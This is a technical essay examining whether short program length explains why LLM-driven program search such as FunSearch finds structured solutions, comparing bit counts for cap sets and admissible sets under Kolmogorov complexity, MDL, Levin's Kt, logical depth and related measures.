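# Description length as a reason to expect structured solutions from program search

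## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In program search, a computer looks for code that produces the answer to a problem instead of looking for the answer directly. The system generates many candidate programs, runs each of them, scores the results and builds new candidates from the best ones. A program's output, called its object, can be a set of points, a sequence of numbers or a packing of items into bins. Researchers were evolving programs this way long before large language models existed, mostly under the name genetic programming. Interest grew after December 2023, when Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, in which a language model writes the candidates. FunSearch found cap sets, a well-studied mathematical object, that were larger than any mathematicians had known.

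Its developers attributed this success partly to how short the programs are. In the announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that the system favours "highly compact programs", meaning solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that outputs the solution). They said that short programs can describe very large objects, so the search can handle problems where good answers are extremely rare, and that researchers find short programs easier to understand.

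The claim is more guarded in the scientific paper published the same day. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch looks for solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity only "in a loose sense", and they presented the link between compactness and success as a belief. Their example is a set of more than 200,000 vectors that a few lines of code can generate.

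Romera-Paredes (2024) gave the fullest version of the reasoning in a conference talk, *FunSearch*, hypothesizing that most problems people care about are structured, and so their solutions have short programs. A search through programs has an implicit prior for objects with concise descriptions, meaning that it favors them before any candidate is scored. If the hypothesis is right, this preference steers the search towards good solutions.

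The idea is still in use. Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a talk from June 2026, listed the search for "short" programs among the things that had mattered. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, made a similar case for AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of code. They pointed out that many elegant objects have short descriptions as code, and that many different programs can generate the same optimal object, which gives the search several routes to it. Many mediocre objects, on the other hand, are local optima: no small change improves them, so a search that edits the object directly gets stuck there. Such objects may have no simple program at all, in which case a search through programs would tend to pass them by. (Georgiev and colleagues wrote that program space "might" act as a prior for simplicity. They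 did not test it separately.)

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, objects that FunSearch's developers neither made the Kolmogorov claim precise nor presented evidence for it. Judging whether that is fair requires knowing what the system does and what the terms mean.

### The cap set problem and the FunSearch loop

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, chosen from the 3^n points of an n-dimensional grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, so a line can leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. The problem is to find the largest cap set.

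In two dimensions there are nine points and twelve lines, and the largest cap set has four points. Romera-Paredes gave (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2) as an example. Adding any fifth point completes a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (1,0) and (0,1), since the three add up to (3,3). Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points and therefore 2^6561 subsets, far too many to try.

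For the cap set problem, a person writes a fixed skeleton program, and FunSearch evolves one function inside it. The skeleton is a greedy algorithm that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line, until no such point remains. The evolved function assigns each point its priority. As Fawzi noted, this guarantees a valid cap set, though a poor priority function gives a small one.

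The starting function returns 0.0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In two dimensions, the skeleton first takes (0,0) and (0,1), which rules out (0,2). It then takes (1,0) and (1,1), after which every remaining point would complete a line. The result has four points, which is the most any function can achieve in two dimensions.

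It does not stay that way. The same procedure in n dimensions picks exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2, and there are 2^n of those. That makes 8 points in three dimensions, where the maximum is 9, and 256 in eight dimensions, where mathematicians already had a cap set of 496. FunSearch's best priority function reached 512. The job of the search is to close gaps like this one, and it does so by repeating a short cycle:

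1. The system draws two priority functions from a pool of earlier programs. It favours high scores and, among functions with identical scores, shorter code.
2. It puts the two functions into a prompt, the worse one first, labels them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the empty header of a version 2.
3. A language model completes version 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and did not train it on the problem.
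4. The evaluator, a fixed piece of code, runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. That count is the score.
5. The system discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output, and it stores the rest in the pool.

The pool is split into several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island, so that one unpromising lineage of programs does not take over the run. The published results took on the order of a million programs.

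Compactness is only one of several candidate explanations for why program search works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed components one at a time on a related problem and found that the skeleton and the evolutionary feedback were particularly important. Without the skeleton, the method still searched through programs, but each program had to output the full ordered list of vectors itself, and the results were much worse. Searching through programs was evidently not enough by itself, and the results also depended heavily on what a person had already written into the skeleton.

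### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints x and then halts. Romera-Paredes illustrated it with two strings, "abababababababab" and "kasjiovmoisoeimpsl". In Python, print("ab"*8) produces the first string with 13 characters of code, while quoting it in full takes 25. The second string has no obvious program shorter than the one that quotes it in full, which takes 27 characters.

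With strings this short the saving is slight, but it grows quickly. A million repetitions of "ab" make two million letters, and the program for them has 19 characters, because only the repeat count needs to grow. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings. A general bound in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Objects with much shorter programs are therefore rare, which is why calling them "structured" is informative.

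Changing the language fixed in the definition changes K(x) by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on x. Suppose p is the shortest Java program that prints x. A Java interpreter written in Lisp, followed by p, is a Lisp program that prints x, so the shortest Lisp program that prints x is longer than p by at most the length of the interpreter. A Lisp interpreter written in Java gives the same kind of bound in the other direction.

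The constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it matters for a short string such as "kasjiovmoisoeimpsl". An interpreter is much longer than that string, and one could design a language in which a single symbol prints it. The talk's two strings therefore illustrate the idea but are not, strictly speaking, an instance of it. The same caution applies to any comparison in which the programs and the object are small.

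A more serious limitation is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. (Such a string must exist, since there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.) But this program would be much shorter than a million bits, and it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the supposed program were longer, the same argument would work with a higher threshold, because writing down a larger number takes only a few extra digits.

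Running all the shorter programs to see what they print does not help either, because some of them never halt and there is no general method for telling which.

We can still prove that K(x) is small, because the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). A few lines of code found by FunSearch therefore show that the object they print has low complexity, even without a proof that the code is minimal. A failed search establishes very little, because the object may have no short program or may have one that the search did not reach.

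### Minimum description length

Kolmogorov complexity concerns programs that reproduce an object exactly. Data from the world usually contain errors and accidents, and a program that reproduces all of them will often be long for uninteresting reasons. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) deals with this by splitting the description into two parts. In the notation of Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

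L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the data D with the help of the hypothesis.

Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places. Writing it out in full takes 1,000 bits. In some agreed code, the rule "alternate" might take 20 bits and the number of exceptions another 10. Each exception then takes 10 bits, which is enough to pick out one position in a thousand, so the total is 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 bits. Building the three exceptions into the rule would make it fit the data perfectly, but this only moves their bits from L(D|H) to L(H) and doesn't reduce the total that MDL minimizes.

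Whether a rule is worth stating can depend on the code. With 100 exceptions, the same scheme takes 1,030 bits, and stating the rule no longer shortens the description. A code that specifies the whole set of 100 positions at once needs only about 465 bits for them, and with that code the rule shortens the description again. Grünwald regards the choice of a code for hypotheses as a real difficulty for this simple version of MDL. Allowing arbitrary programs as hypotheses also brings back the uncomputability of K(x). Practical versions therefore use a more restricted language in which the shortest description can be found, although they miss some regularities as a result.

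In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the idea of measuring complexity by program length. Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978, in a paper that *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) treats as the start of the field.

The two ideas apply at different points in the argument about program search. A cap set program has no data to fit and no exceptions to list. FunSearch scores it by the number of points it produces, with no penalty for code length, and prefers shorter code only when drawing programs from the pool. FunSearch is therefore not an MDL method, although people sometimes discuss it as one. MDL is directly relevant when the task is to find a program from examples, such as the opening terms of a sequence, and the program may get some of them wrong.

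### Three conclusions from one premise

When a short program builds an object, advocates of program search conclude that the object is structured, that the program will transfer to cases the search never scored, and that people can learn something from the code. Each conclusion needs its own argument and evidence, because some can be true when others are false.

The conclusion that the object is structured comes closest to following from the premise alone. A program much shorter than a list of the object's parts cannot contain the list, so it must exploit some regularity. Showing that the program is that short still requires counting its bits, which for a cap set includes the skeleton as well as the priority function. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* points out that a program that tries every subset of the grid and keeps the largest cap set is also very short,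 though it would never finish, so running time must be limited too. Here, a structured object is one that a program much shorter than a list of its parts can build in modest time.

Whether the best solutions to a given problem are structured in this sense is an empirical question. Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it was not clear beforehand whether optimal cap sets have short descriptions. Georgiev and colleagues accept that for some problems the optimum has no simple description, even as a program. In most of their work, they evolved programs that search for an object within a time limit, often starting from the best one found so far, rather than programs that construct it directly. The length of such a search program does not measure the complexity of the object it finds.

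Evidence from admissible sets, which are finite building blocks for cap sets in high dimensions, suggests that FunSearch leans towards structure. In one experiment, three of five runs found an admissible set of the full possible size. All three sets had a particular symmetry, although fewer than 1% of the full-size sets have it. Three full-size sets drawn at random would all have this symmetry less than once in a million times, so something in the system makes symmetric sets more likely. The result does not show whether the cause is the shortness of the code, the tendencies of the language model or the way the skeleton uses the priorities.

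A short program can still fail to transfer to the next case. For example, an obvious short program for the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles each term, so it gives 32 next. But these numbers are also the most regions you can cut a disc into by joining 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on its edge with straight lines, and with six points the number is 31. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, argues that a short program cannot reproduce an unseen continuation by accident, and that a program long enough to store the continuation is no longer short. This is a good reason to think a program has real structure once it has predicted the continuation correctly. It gives much less reason to expect a correct prediction from a program that has only matched the terms already seen. Justifying that expectation requires a result from learning theory, with assumptions about where the new cases come from.

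In mathematics, the gap affects how researchers set up the search. A priority function that builds a large cap set in eight dimensions will also run in nine, but a search that scores it only in eight doesn't reward it for doing well in nine. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted formulas that hold for every size, they used a separate "generalizer mode", in which the evaluator scores each program over a range of sizes. They found this harder than looking for a good object of one fixed size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested transfer directly in bin packing by running evolved rules on larger instances than the search had used, and the rules did well.

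The main evidence that people can learn from the code comes from those who read it. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said of FunSearch's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." The best-documented example is the symmetry just mentioned. The researchers noticed that a priority function for admissible sets in twelve dimensions treated the coordinates as four groups of three, with the members of each group four places apart. They checked the set it built and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this property, a much smaller space, and found far larger sets. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like C^n for some constant C, and the work raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

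That is real learning, and a bare list of vectors would have made it much harder. It is less clear that the learning was possible because the code was short. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention another cause, which is that a language model trained on human code tends to write code with human traits. Some of the short programs are also not very readable. One priority function in the supplement builds a set of 43,596 vectors from about a dozen lines, most of them sums of products of neighbouring coordinates, and it is hard to see what idea, if any, the products express. The researchers had to simplify even the program for the 512-point cap set by hand before they could state the construction explicitly.

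## Counting bits: when a program is shorter than the object it builds

Inferring a structured object from a short program relies on a counting argument that works only if the program is shorter than a list of the object's parts. The two lengths are surprisingly close for FunSearch's best-known result, the 512-point cap set, but the program is much shorter than the list for the far larger sets behind the lower bound on C.

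### The counting argument

A program is a string of bits. There is one string of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than k bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and each prints at most one object, so fewer than 2^k objects have a program that short. Shortening an n-bit string by more than c bits requires a program shorter than n − c bits. So fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings of n bits can be shortened by that much, which is fewer than one in 2^c. This holds in every programming language, as long as we choose the language before the string.

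The same reasoning works for any finite collection of objects. If the collection has 2^m members, we can number them and store any one as its m-bit number, which we call its stored copy. Fewer than one member in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than its stored copy.

A limit on program length excludes memorized solutions for large objects. If a search accepts only programs shorter than L bits, and a stored copy of the object takes more than L bits, no accepted program can contain that copy.

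The length of a stored copy depends on which collection of sets is numbered, though. Numbering only the symmetric sets gives shorter numbers than numbering all sets, but it assumes the symmetry in advance.

FunSearch's published settings don't limit program length. For cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues limit each program to 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. The argument therefore applies only to individual programs that FunSearch found, and only after someone has measured their length.

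### The 512-point cap set

The cap set has 512 points with eight coordinates each, or 4,096 coordinates in all. Each coordinate has three possible values, so it takes log2(3), or about 1.585, bits to write. Writing out all the coordinates takes about 6,490 bits.

That is more than necessary, because a list also records the order of its entries, and a set has no order. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, which describes a later program search that also reached 512 points, put the number of ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 grid points at about 10^779. That is roughly 2^2,590, so a stored copy of the cap set takes about 2,590 bits, or 323 bytes. Almost all of the 3,900 bits saved had gone on the order. (The order was not worthless to the researchers. FunSearch's program happened to output the 128 points without any zeros first, and this was the regularity that prompted them to analyse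 the set.)

The priority function that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published for this cap set has about 630 characters, including spaces and line breaks but not the header, which the skeleton supplies. At 8 bits per character, the usual size in a text file, the function takes 5,040 bits, which is shorter than the list of coordinates but almost twice as long as the stored copy. At 2 bits per character it takes 1,260 bits, about half as long as the stored copy. The function and the stored copy are the same length at about 4.1 bits per character.

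Two bits is a plausible figure. The function consists of about 180 names, numbers and symbols, of which only about 30 are different. A code that uses 6 bits for each of the 180, plus the line breaks and indentation, needs around 1,300 bits. That code is tailored to this function, and specifying its 30 or so symbols from a general vocabulary of a thousand would add about 300 bits. Even then, the function is nearly a thousand bits shorter than the stored copy.

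FunSearch itself measures length in characters, which makes the comparison much less favourable to the function it found. Base64, a standard way of writing arbitrary bytes as printable text, turns the 323 bytes into 432 characters, and the code to unpack them might take another 200. A memorized solution could have been about as long as the function FunSearch found, so a preference for shorter code would have given little reason to choose between them.

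Seeing the program and the object side by side can easily give a different impression, because printing the points as ordinary lists of numbers is one of the most wasteful ways to encode them. Printed this way, the 512 points fill about 13,300 characters, some twenty times the length of the function. The DeepMind announcement by Fawzi and Romera Paredes pictures such a comparison, with a priority function on the left and a dense block of digits on the right.

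There is better evidence that the cap set is structured, but it comes from the version that the researchers simplified by hand. They described the set as four groups of 128 points. The first, for example, contains the points without zeros in which at least two of three mirrored pairs of coordinates agree. The other groups need tables of permitted positions, which take over 400 characters as text but only about 110 bits to specify. That is enough to choose 24 of the 70 possible sets of four positions, split them into groups of 8 and 16, and choose 8 of the 56 possible triples. The rest of the program has just under 800 characters. At 2 bits per character, this brings the whole description to about 1,700 bits, and it needs no greedy skeleton.

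This description is more than 800 bits shorter than the stored copy, so by the counting argument fewer than one in 2^800 of the 512-point subsets has a description this short in the same code. The total stays slightly below 2,590 bits even at 3 bits per character, but exceeds it at 8.

### What the skeleton contributes

The 630-character priority function builds the cap set only together with the skeleton. Its length is therefore an upper bound on K(x|s), the complexity of the cap set x given the skeleton s, rather than on the complexity of x alone. K(x|s) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given s as input.

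A program can be much shorter than the object it builds. The skeleton builds a 256-point cap set from the starting function, "return 0.0". Storing that set would take about 1,550 bits, but the function has only ten characters and contains none of that information.

With comments removed, the cap set skeleton has about 700 characters. The skeleton and the evolved function together have roughly 1,340 characters, or 2,680 bits at 2 bits per character. This is slightly longer than the stored copy, although the stored copy would also need code to unpack it. At 8 bits per character, the whole program is longer than even the list of coordinates.

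The relevant total depends on the question. K(x|s) is the right quantity for checking whether the search put a copy of the answer in the evolved function. The skeleton cannot contain the answer, because the researchers wrote it before they had the 512-point set and used the same skeleton in every dimension. To check whether the cap set is structured in its own right, one has to count the skeleton's bits too. K(x|s) is informative only if nobody built the skeleton around the object. If the skeleton already contained the 512 points, K(x|s) would be close to zero whether or not the set was structured.

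The skeleton also simplifies the evolved function's task, because the function can set priorities without taking into account which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found it perhaps surprising that this works, and they got no better results by letting the function use the current set in a more sophisticated way. The skeleton handles how points exclude one another, so the function can give high priorities to many points that do not belong in the set, as long as the greedy step rejects them.

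Relying on the skeleton in this way makes the function shorter, but sometimes harder to read. FunSearch's first priority function for a full-size admissible set in twelve dimensions had about 310 characters. To understand it, the researchers continued the search but subtracted a millionth of a point from the score for every vector left out of the set despite having a higher priority than some vector in it. This favours functions that describe the set more tightly and rely less on the greedy step. The resulting function also builds a full-size set. It has about 750 characters, but the researchers found that it made the regularities easier to see.

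A full-size set here contains 792 vectors, one for each way of choosing seven nonzero positions out of twelve. A stored copy only needs to record whether each nonzero entry is a 1 or a 2, which takes 792 × 7 = 5,544 bits. At 8 bits per character, the first function takes about 2,500 bits and the more readable one about 6,000. The more readable function is therefore longer than the stored copy, which counts against the idea that shorter programs are always easier to understand.

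### The admissible set behind the 2.2202 bound

The admissible set that gives the lower bound of 2.2202 is far larger, with 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions. Writing out all the coordinates therefore takes about 9.05 million bits.

As with the cap set, a better code reduces this figure. By definition, every vector in the set has exactly 17 nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions. There are 346,104 ways to choose the positions, and specifying which of these occur takes about 310,000 bits. Each vector then needs 17 more bits to specify which of its nonzero entries are 1 and which are 2. The total is about 4.36 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte.

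The published priority function, which the researchers had lightly edited, among other things by removing unused lines, has about 540 characters. That is 4,330 bits at 8 bits per character and 1,080 bits at 2. The skeleton is longer than the one for cap sets, but together they still have fewer than 4,000 characters. Even at 8 bits per character, the complete program is less than 1% as long as the stored copy. In bits, the two cases compare as follows:

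| Description | 512-point cap set | 237,984-vector admissible set |
|---|---:|---:|
| All coordinates | 6,490 | 9,050,000 |
| Stored copy, no symmetry assumed | 2,590 | 4,360,000 |
| Evolved function at 8 bits per character | 5,040 | 4,330 |
| Evolved function at 2 bits per character | 1,260 | 1,080 |
| Function and skeleton at 8 bits per character | 10,700 | under 32,000 |
| Function and skeleton at 2 bits per character | 2,680 | under 8,000 |

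For the admissible set, the program is shorter than the object whichever encoding we choose. But most of the saving comes from the skeleton, which the researchers wrote after noticing the symmetry in twelve dimensions. The skeleton divides the 24 coordinates into eight groups of three and represents each group by a digit from 0 to 6, which stands for a pattern such as (0,0,1) or (0,1,2). It then expands each string of eight digits into all the vectors obtained by rotating the coordinates within the groups.

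With this skeleton, 736 strings of eight digits generate all 237,984 vectors. Storing the strings takes about 10,600 bits if their order does not matter. The symmetry reduces the description by a factor of about 400, and the evolved function reduces it by a further factor of 2.4 to 10, depending on how many bits each character is counted as.

There may be an even shorter table. Apart from rounding, the priority function gives the same value to all eight rotations of a string, and the strings in the published set appear to come in complete groups of eight rotations. If they all do, the table needs only 92 strings, or about 2,070 bits, which is less than half the length of the evolved function at 8 bits per character. The case for structure still holds, because the table is short only because of two symmetries that almost no set of this size has. But a short description need not look like a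 formula, since a small table combined with the right symmetry can be just as short.

Zhai and colleagues have since found a larger admissible set, with 1,270,863 vectors in 27 dimensions, which raises the bound to 2.2203. Writing out its coordinates would take about 54 million bits. In their method, the language model writes a program with several alternatives at marked places, and a separate search picks one alternative for each place. These choices store very little information about the answer. The program for this set allowed about 10^15 combinations, so naming one takes 50 bits, about the size of six characters of text.

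### The break-even rule

These examples follow a simple rule. Suppose a task has N answers, each of which takes b bits to store, and a rule that produces all of them takes R bits. The table takes N × b bits, so it is the shorter option as long as

N × b < R,

and the rule becomes shorter once N exceeds R/b. (Both options need some surrounding code, which shifts the threshold by a constant.)

Storing the 512-point cap set takes about 5 bits per point. The evolved function is as long as a stored list of about 250 points if each character takes 2 bits, and about 1,000 points if each takes 8. The function is therefore shorter than the stored cap set at 2 bits per character but longer at 8. Each vector in the large admissible set takes about 18 bits to store. Even with the whole skeleton included at 8 bits per character, the rule is shorter than a list of 1,800 vectors, and the set has more than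 a hundred times as many.

The argument gets stronger as objects grow because N × b grows while R may hardly change. A program that works for every size needs only a different value of n, and doubling n adds one bit. This assumes that the same rule keeps producing good objects at larger sizes, which we can't establish by counting bits.

The argument is weak for small objects. The largest cap set in three dimensions has nine of the 27 grid points, and storing it directly takes about 22 bits. That is less than three characters at 8 bits each, so even "return 0.0" is longer. A priority function that builds this cap set may well express a real pattern, but its length is not evidence that it does.

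The rule also applies to parts of a program. In the hand-simplified construction of the 512-point cap set, one table lists eight permitted triples of positions, which contain about 30 bits. Replacing the table with code that generated the triples would shorten the description only if that code fit into about 15 characters at 2 bits each. A table inside a short program may therefore mean either that its entries have no pattern or that the pattern would take more bits to state than the table does.

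Many tasks that ask for a program from examples involve little data. Ten outputs, each a whole number below 1,000, take about 100 bits to store. At 8 bits per character, a rule would have to fit into 12 characters to be shorter than a table of those outputs. If it doesn't, a search that minimises length will choose the table, even when the rule is correct.

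## Short programs that run for a long time

A program's length in bits doesn't measure how long the program takes to run. If running time doesn't matter, a very short program can describe the best solution to almost any problem, whether or not that solution has a pattern.

### Exhaustive search

One version of the exhaustive program mentioned earlier goes through every subset of the eight-dimensional grid from the largest size down and prints the first cap set it finds, which is therefore a largest possible one. In Python, this program takes just under 200 characters, or about 1,550 bits at 8 bits per character. It is shorter than the stored 512-point cap set, which takes 2,590 bits, and far shorter than FunSearch's function and skeleton, which take 1,340 characters. Adapting the program to another dimension requires changing only a couple of numbers.

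The program describes a set that perhaps nobody has seen. The largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points, as FunSearch showed, and at most 771, according to a computer-assisted proof cited in *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026). The exact size is unknown, but a Python program of under 200 characters describes a cap set of that size.

The same trick works for any problem with finitely many candidates and an evaluator that can score each of them. Suppose the best way to pack a certain list of items looked like the result of coin tosses. "The first packing with the highest score" would still describe it in a few words, plus the list of items. (This covers only the first of several equally good packings. Any other one needs extra bits to say which it is.)

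A short program for a good solution isn't evidence that the problem is structured, because a short program can also find the best solution to an unstructured problem by exhaustive search. Romera-Paredes's hypothesis that good solutions have short programs because most problems we care about are structured is therefore substantial only if the programs must also finish in a reasonable time. FunSearch's developers didn't include running time in the hypothesis, although they knew that exhaustive search is hopeless here. Fawzi pointed out in his talk that any generic algorithm for the problem takes time doubly exponential in the dimension, since the grid has 2^(3^n) subsets.

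In his first paper on complexity, Kolmogorov called it an "important drawback" that his definition ignores the effort of running the program (quoted in Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016, *Algorithmic statistics*). He expected that for some simple objects x, "all short programs that produce x require an unrealistically long computation". He planned a paper on the trade-off between program length and running time, but never published it.

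### Adding the logarithm of running time

Leonid Levin proposed a repair that keeps everything in bits. His measure, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of

|p| + log2 t

over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of the program in bits and t is the number of steps it runs for. Every doubling of the running time adds one bit.

Moving a program to another machine typically adds a fixed number of bits to its length and multiplies its running time by a fixed factor. Taking the logarithm of the running time turns that factor into a fixed number of bits too, so the two kinds of overhead match, as Vereshchagin and Shen note. This is a reason to use the logarithm even though it may look too lenient.

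In eight dimensions, the exhaustive search has to reject nearly all of the 2^6561 subsets before it gets down to sets of 771 points, so its running time adds about 6,561 bits, far more than the stored copy takes. A better-informed search could check only the subsets with exactly 512 points. There are about 2^2590 of those, so the running time would add as much as 2,590 bits, which is the length of the stored copy.

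Suppose the object we want is number i in some ordering of the candidates. A program can store i, which takes about log2 i bits, or it can try the candidates in order until it reaches number i. The search takes at least i steps, so Kt adds at least log2 i bits for its running time. Under Kt, blind search therefore has no real advantage over storing the answer.

Twenty bits of running time correspond to about a million steps.

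| Program | Length | Log of running time | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exhaustive search, all subsets | 400 | 6,560 | 6,960 |
| Exhaustive search, 512-point subsets only | 400 | up to 2,590 | 2,990 |
| Stored copy with code to unpack it | 2,990 | 20 | 3,010 |
| FunSearch's function and skeleton | 2,680 | 20 | 2,700 |
| Construction simplified by hand | 1,700 | 20 | 1,720 |

FunSearch's program now scores better than exhaustive search, but its lead over the stored copy is still narrow and depends on the generous encoding. The simplified construction has a comfortable lead.

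Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate Kt with prime numbers. A short program can search for a prime with n binary digits, so some such prime has a Kolmogorov complexity of only about log n bits. But the fastest deterministic method they knew of took about 2^(n/2) steps, which gives an upper bound on Kt of about n/2. For a prime of 1,000 binary digits, that bound is roughly 500 bits, compared with a Kolmogorov complexity of a few dozen. Conversely, if some n-digit primes have a low Kt, running all the short programs for a suitable number of steps each will find one in roughly 2^Kt steps. A low Kt therefore amounts to a fast explicit construction, which is much closer to what people want from program search than a low Kolmogorov complexity.

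Unlike K, Kt is also computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out. A program that simply stores x gives an upper limit on Kt(x). Any better program must be shorter than this limit and must finish within a known number of steps. There are only finitely many programs to try, and we can stop each one when its time is up, so programs that never halt cause no trouble. (The computation would still take absurdly long.)

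### What a time limit does

Program search systems set a time limit instead of computing Kt. The limit is a crude version of Kt's penalty on running time, since the system ignores differences in running time below the limit and rejects any program that exceeds it.

FunSearch's 30-second limit for cap sets allows perhaps 30 billion steps, or about 35 bits. That is too few for exhaustive search in eight dimensions, or even in four, where there are 2^81 subsets. In three dimensions there are only 2^27 subsets, about 134 million, and a fast program could check them all within the limit.

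The limit does much less to discourage moderate searches. Thirty-five bits is about the length of four characters at 8 bits each, so for any program that passes, Kt is almost the same as length. More generous limits hardly change this. Georgiev and colleagues list up to 20 minutes on one processor for FunSearch in general, compared with hours in parallel on specialized chips for AlphaEvolve, but even a million times more computing adds only 20 bits. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 118 bits. Kt therefore excludes impossibly long computations, but running time has little effect on how it ranks the rest.

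### Logical depth

Another approach measures time separately from length. Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as, roughly, the time it takes to build the object from a near-shortest description. One of his examples is an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but having it saves a lot of calculation. A record of coin tosses saves no calculation, even though it contains a lot of information.

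Vereshchagin and Shen trace how Bennett arrived at his definition. He first considered the running time of the shortest program, but this depends too much on the choice of machine. He then allowed programs up to s bits longer than the shortest. In the final version, he took the fastest program that cannot itself be compressed by s bits or more.

This last condition excludes a program that prints the ephemeris from a stored copy, which is fast but contains the whole table and could be compressed a lot. It allows a program that prints the coin tosses the same way, because no shorter program would produce them. That program is also fast, so the tosses are shallow. A row of zeros is shallow too, because a tiny loop prints it quickly.

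The case for program search needs good solutions to be shallow as well as simple. The largest cap set in eight dimensions is simple, because a short program can find it by exhaustive search. But that program is of no use to a search with a 30-second limit, which needs a quick program of similar length that builds the same set. The existence of the exhaustive program doesn't tell us whether there is one.

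### The regular part and the random part

Many objects combine a pattern with details that have none. Kolmogorov's structure function, which he presented in 1973, separates the two, while Kt and logical depth do not. Here, a model of a string x is a finite set of strings that includes x. For each number of bits a, the structure function gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest such set that can be described in at most a bits. This logarithm is the number of bits it takes to pick x out of the set.

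Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a string x made of random bits followed by equally many zeros. Say there are 1,000 of each. Describing the set of all 2,000-bit strings takes perhaps 20 bits, and picking out x from that set takes 2,000 more. Describing the set of 2,000-bit strings whose second half is all zeros takes perhaps 30 bits, and picking out x then takes only 1,000. Ten more bits of description have saved 1,000. We can go on to add the random bits of x to the description one at a time, but this doesn't reduce the total, because each one makes the description one bit longer and leaves one less bit to pick out.

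The point where a longer model stops shortening the total description, here 30 bits, is the string's sophistication, which Moshe Koppel developed as a concept in the 1980s. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes it as the smallest amount of "non-random" information in a two-part program of near-minimal length. A typical sequence of coin tosses has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but *Meaningful Information* reports that its sophistication is about zero.

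The description length of the admissible set behind the 2.2202 bound drops similarly, because stating the set's symmetry takes a few thousand bits and saves more than four million.

Sophistication doesn't account for exhaustive search, however. It places no limit on running time, and it can't be much larger than K(x), because one possible model is the set that contains only x. Anything that a short program can print, however slowly, therefore has low sophistication. The largest cap set in eight dimensions has little structure by this measure, even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that sophistication and logical depth are closely related, but only on a time scale given by the Busy Beaver function. That function grows faster than anything a program can compute, so the scale is far too coarse to distinguish a program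 that runs for a second from one that runs for a century.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate pattern from noise and also limit running time. Their second objection to sophistication is that nobody can prove that a particular string has more than a certain amount of it, and that limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

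Their own measure, epiplexity, applies to data X drawn from a probability distribution. We consider only programs P that can both sample possible data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. Among these we choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

This is the two-part sum from MDL, with the bits for the data averaged over the distribution. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The average number of bits for the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that looks random to anyone with that much computing time.

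Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, either 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are eight possible neighborhoods, so every rule fits into 8 bits. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random starting row. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. With rule 54, the models improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

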